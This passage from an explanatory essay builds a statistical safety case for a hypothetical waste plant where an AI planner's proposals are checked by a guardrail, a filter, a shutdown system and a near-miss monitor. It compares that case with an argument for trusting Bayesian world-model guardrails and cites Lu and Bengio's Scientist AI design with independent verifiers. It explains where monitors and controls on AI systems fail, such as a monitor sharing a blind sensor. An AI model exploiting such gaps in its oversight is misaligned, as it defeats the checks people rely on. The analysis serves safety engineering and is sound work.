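Engineers often present the evidence for a dangerous system as a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose the waste plant expects 2,000 proposals in its first year, and its managers want to show that the probability of toxic gas escaping into the building is at most 2%. They could rest this on four claims:

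| Claim | Evidence | Sample size | Assumptions | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's proposals use only the 40 listed types of waste | Machine-checked proof of a filter that rejects all others | None, because the proof covers every input | Labels match contents | A mislabelled drum |
| At most 0.1% of proposals are near misses (99% confidence) | Sealed trials of randomly drawn proposals, with no near misses | 5,000 | Same planner, guardrail and mix of wastes; small trials behave like full-size ones | The contract with the paint factory, or a retrained guardrail |
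| The shutdown system fails in at most 1% of near misses (99% confidence) | Test releases of gas, with no failures | 460 | Test gases resemble those in real near misses | A gas that the sensor can't detect |
| The near-miss rate has not risen to 1% | E-process with an alarm at 100 | Roughly 330 proposals to detect a rate of 1% | The sensor registers near misses | An alarm, or a harm with no precursor |

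Gas escapes only if a near miss occurs and the shutdown system fails. The probability of an escape is therefore at most 0.1% × 1%, or 1 in 100,000, for each proposal, and at most 2% over the year. Each of the two statistical limits has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the managers can be 98% confident in the result.

The filter enforces part of premise 5, since the plant never has to judge a type of waste it hasn't tested. The filter doesn't stop the proportions of waste types from changing, so the plant also needs the monitor and may need to reweight its trials.

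The argument is weakest where its claims depend on each other. Suppose the mixtures that the guardrail gets wrong tend to produce unusual gases, and the sensor misses half of them. At a near-miss rate of 0.1%, the expected rate of escapes would then rise from one every fifty years to one a year. The monitor uses the same sensor, so it would also be slower to sound the alarm. The engineers should therefore analyse the gas from the sealed trials with a different instrument, and test the shutdown system on the most unusual gases they find.

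Larger systems have more problems of this kind. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, notes that probabilistic guarantees can miss rare events and are hard to combine, especially when a system mixes AI with traditional software. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit led by researchers in cryptography and AI safety, plans to study which guarantees still hold when people combine components into larger systems.

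Lu and Bengio propose an architecture that would use the Scientist AI predictor much as the plant uses its guardrail. The predictor estimates the consequences of an action, while conventional software controls, independent verifiers and monitors provide further evidence before the action goes ahead. Lu and Bengio call these controls "partially independent", so a safety case would have to establish how independent they are.

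### Comparison with the argument from convergence

The plant's safety case treats the five premises very differently:

| Argument from convergence to trust | The plant's safety case |
|---|---|
| 1. A consistency theorem covers the model class | Not needed |
| 2. The dataset is large enough | The required number of trials follows from the chosen limit and confidence |
| 3. The class contains the truth | Not needed, because the trials count errors whatever their cause |
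| 4. Q is close to P_n | Not needed, because the trials test Q itself |
| 5. Deployment resembles the data | Still needed, but the filter enforces part of it and the monitor checks part of it |
| Conclusion: people may treat the system's probabilities of harm as the truth | Conclusion: one kind of accident is unlikely in one plant for one year |

The narrower conclusion is a real loss because the plant's method can't supply a guardrail for a general-purpose assistant. Such an assistant has no list of 40 permitted inputs, its advice may do harm years later in places where nobody is measuring, and many of its actions can't be tested in sealed trials. Proponents of Bayesian world models want a guardrail for these situations.

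The consistency theorem supports none of the four claims, but it is still useful to the designers. A guardrail that blocked every mixture would pass all 5,000 trials but be useless to the plant. The guardrail also has to recognise safe mixtures, and the theorem gives a reason to expect that a learner close to the exact posterior will eventually get better at recognising them with more data.

Engineers may also be able to use the theorem to find faults. If all its conditions hold and the approximation is good, errors on fresh cases should eventually fall towards the lowest level that the available information allows. Suppose the engineers double the training data several times and the guardrail still blocks the same harmless mixtures. The model class may lack the right chemistry, Q may be far from P_n, or convergence may just be slow. To tell which, the engineers would have to investigate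 further, for instance by adding theories to the class or running more computation on the same data.
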